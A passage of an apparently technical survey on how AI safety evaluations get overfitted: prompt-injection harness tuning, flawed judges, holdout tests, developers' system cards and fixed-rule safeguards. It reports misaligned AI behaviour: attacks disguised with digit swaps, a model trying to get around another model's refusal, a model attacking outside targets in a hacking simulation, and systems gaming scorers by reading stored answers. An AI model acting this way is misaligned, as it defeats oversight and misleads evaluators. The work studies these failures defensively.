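| Untouched holdout, GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.9% (version 12) |

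Before the holdout test, Khan and colleagues found that their judge had been counting prompt injections as successful when a model's summary merely mentioned an instruction in a document. Under this judge, the harness had appeared to cut successful injections against GPT-5.3-Codex from 18% to 10% on the new prompts. With a corrected judge, there were no successful injections against that model in the holdout test, even without a harness. Most of the earlier improvement was therefore a judging error, which testing on new prompts had not revealed.

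The holdout had 290 prompts that no earlier step had used, including 215 attacks. With the evolved harness, unsafe replies fell from six to one on Haiku and from five to four on GPT-5.3-Codex, but neither change was statistically significant. Spotlighting alone did as well on Haiku. The evolved harness had a clearer advantage in refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 13.3% to 5.3% on GPT-5.3-Codex, although this could also be chance.

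The gate also wrongly rejected a redesign because unsafe replies from Haiku on the development set rose from two to three. On the holdout, that redesign produced no unsafe replies from GPT-5.3-Codex and matched version 12 on Haiku. The researchers were right to let the rejection stand, because if they had chosen a version by its holdout score, the holdout would no longer have been an independent test.

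A later test on six models gave the best evidence for the harness. Version 12 cut unsafe replies from 29 to 16 out of 225 attacks on MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 23 to 8 on Gemma 4 31B, the two models that were least safe without it. Spotlighting alone left both rates above 9%. But version 12's two reductions were the only significant results among 18 comparisons. If the harness did nothing and the comparisons were independent, two or more significant results would turn up about a fifth of the time.

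In the same series, a rule that improved a score also created a weakness. When the keyword screen found nothing suspicious, the harness sent the chatbot a message saying that it had detected no harm and that the chatbot should complete the task. Attackers could evade the screen by replacing letters with digits, and the harness then sent the same message for harmful requests. On these disguised attacks, version 21 raised the number of harmful tool tasks that Claude Haiku 5.5 completed from none to four out of 25. Rewording the message removed the effect, but the chatbots then refused more harmless tool tasks.

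Nobody labelled these replies by hand, so the report cannot show how many errors the corrected judge still makes. But it includes the rejected versions and unfavourable results, which makes its modest conclusions easier to trust than a single before-and-after figure would be.

### What large developers say about separation

Leading laboratories run safety evaluations while a model is still in training, so they face the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says automated and human evaluations ran continuously during and after training. Specialist teams outside the development group attacked the model and gave the developers only high-level findings, which limits how closely the developers can fit the model to particular attacks.

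Google DeepMind also manually reviewed content flagged by its automated safety tests and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Reviewing only flagged content can correct false alarms but cannot find violations that the tests missed. Google DeepMind is piloting confidential tests with MLCommons and others, using cryptographic checks to verify that the test prompts stay hidden from Google DeepMind and the model's weights stay hidden from the evaluator.

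OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more specific about what OpenAI kept out of training. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had not generated any training data. OpenAI built two further tests after training. In one, a second model has just refused the tested model permission for an action, and the test records whether the tested model tries to get around the refusal. GPT-6 Astra never did, whereas its predecessor tried in 5% of runs.

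The card also treats a model's awareness of grading as a threat to the result. OpenAI says that if a model reasons about how a test will be scored, the test can be treated like one the model saw in training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the model's written reasoning by grading it in training. This matters because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and training on such grades could teach a model to write reassuring text. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

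The UK AI Security Institute found problems that these internal tests had missed. It placed the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, according to the same card. The model often suspected it was in a simulation, so the rate may not apply to real systems.

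The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticises Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, saying that one of the company's system cards describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide that training. A released model then passes by construction, so its passing is weaker evidence of good behaviour. This is the same selection effect as with the 100 versions of a prompt, but across a whole training run. The more closely training followed the scores, the more inflated they are. An evaluation built afterwards avoids this problem only until developers use it to improve the next model.

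Most of these precautions concern prompts, attackers and scenarios rather than the model that grades the answers. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* asks evaluators to explain in their reports how they checked for systems that exploit the scorer, and treats this as a separate issue from leaked test questions.

### Holdouts, second judges and fixed rules

The failures in these loops differ in which safeguard would have caught them:

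| Failure | Frozen holdout, same judge | Second judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt fits particular test cases | Detects it, if large enough | Misses it on the same cases | Can limit copied examples |
| Prompt uses words the judge favours | Misses it | Detects it, unless it favours them too | Usually miss it |
| Label is wrong | Misses it, if its labels share the fault | Detects it only if it ignores the label | Miss it |
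| System reads stored answers | Misses it, if those answers are stored too | Misses it | Can block access |

Wahi suggests that a frozen holdout detects gross instances of writing for the judge, but it would have missed the preamble. Most of the holdouts in that work had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points.

A second judge has a better chance of detecting overfitting to the first. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tested a tuned prompt on new topics and used a second judge from another model family. The tuned prompt did better on the new topics in all three runs, and the gain remained when the second judge scored it. A person also checked 48 pairs of answers, and the second judge agreed with that person at least as well as the original judge did. Tuning against an AI judge can therefore produce real improvement, at least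 by these measures.

A second judge may give a lower score because it is stricter, even if the prompt did not exploit the first judge. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts tuned for a lenient judge carried over better to a strict judge than prompts tuned for a strict judge did to a lenient one. A team should therefore have the second judge score both the original and tuned prompts, then compare the gain under each judge. The second judge also has to be different enough from the first to disagree with it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's alignment assessment partly because its model judges are very similar.

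Fixed rules work best against faults that a program can recognise. Wahi limits each change to one new example and two edited instructions, rejects instructions to read files, and lets no AI reviewer overturn a rejection. Every suite also contains a case that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score sets off an alarm. One such case, included by accident, had exposed systems that scored 100% on 47 contract cases by reading stored answers. Without file access, one of these systems scored 68.1%.

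These safeguards logged 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. In six of them, an AI reviewer had approved a change that then lowered the measured pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total also includes the placeholder rubric, although according to another part of the paper, the automatic gate had accepted it and only a human audit caught it.

The rule that reverses a change when the pass rate falls is also not a fully independent check. On the free-form contract suites, the pass rate comes from an AI judge, so the program would keep a change that raised the judge's scores without improving the answers. Certified tuning avoids this problem for fixed texts with trusted labels. For the new answers that each version of a prompt produces, the team needs a human audit or a second judge whose scores the optimiser never receives. If those scores are used to choose between prompts,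 the loop will be tuned to the second judge as well.
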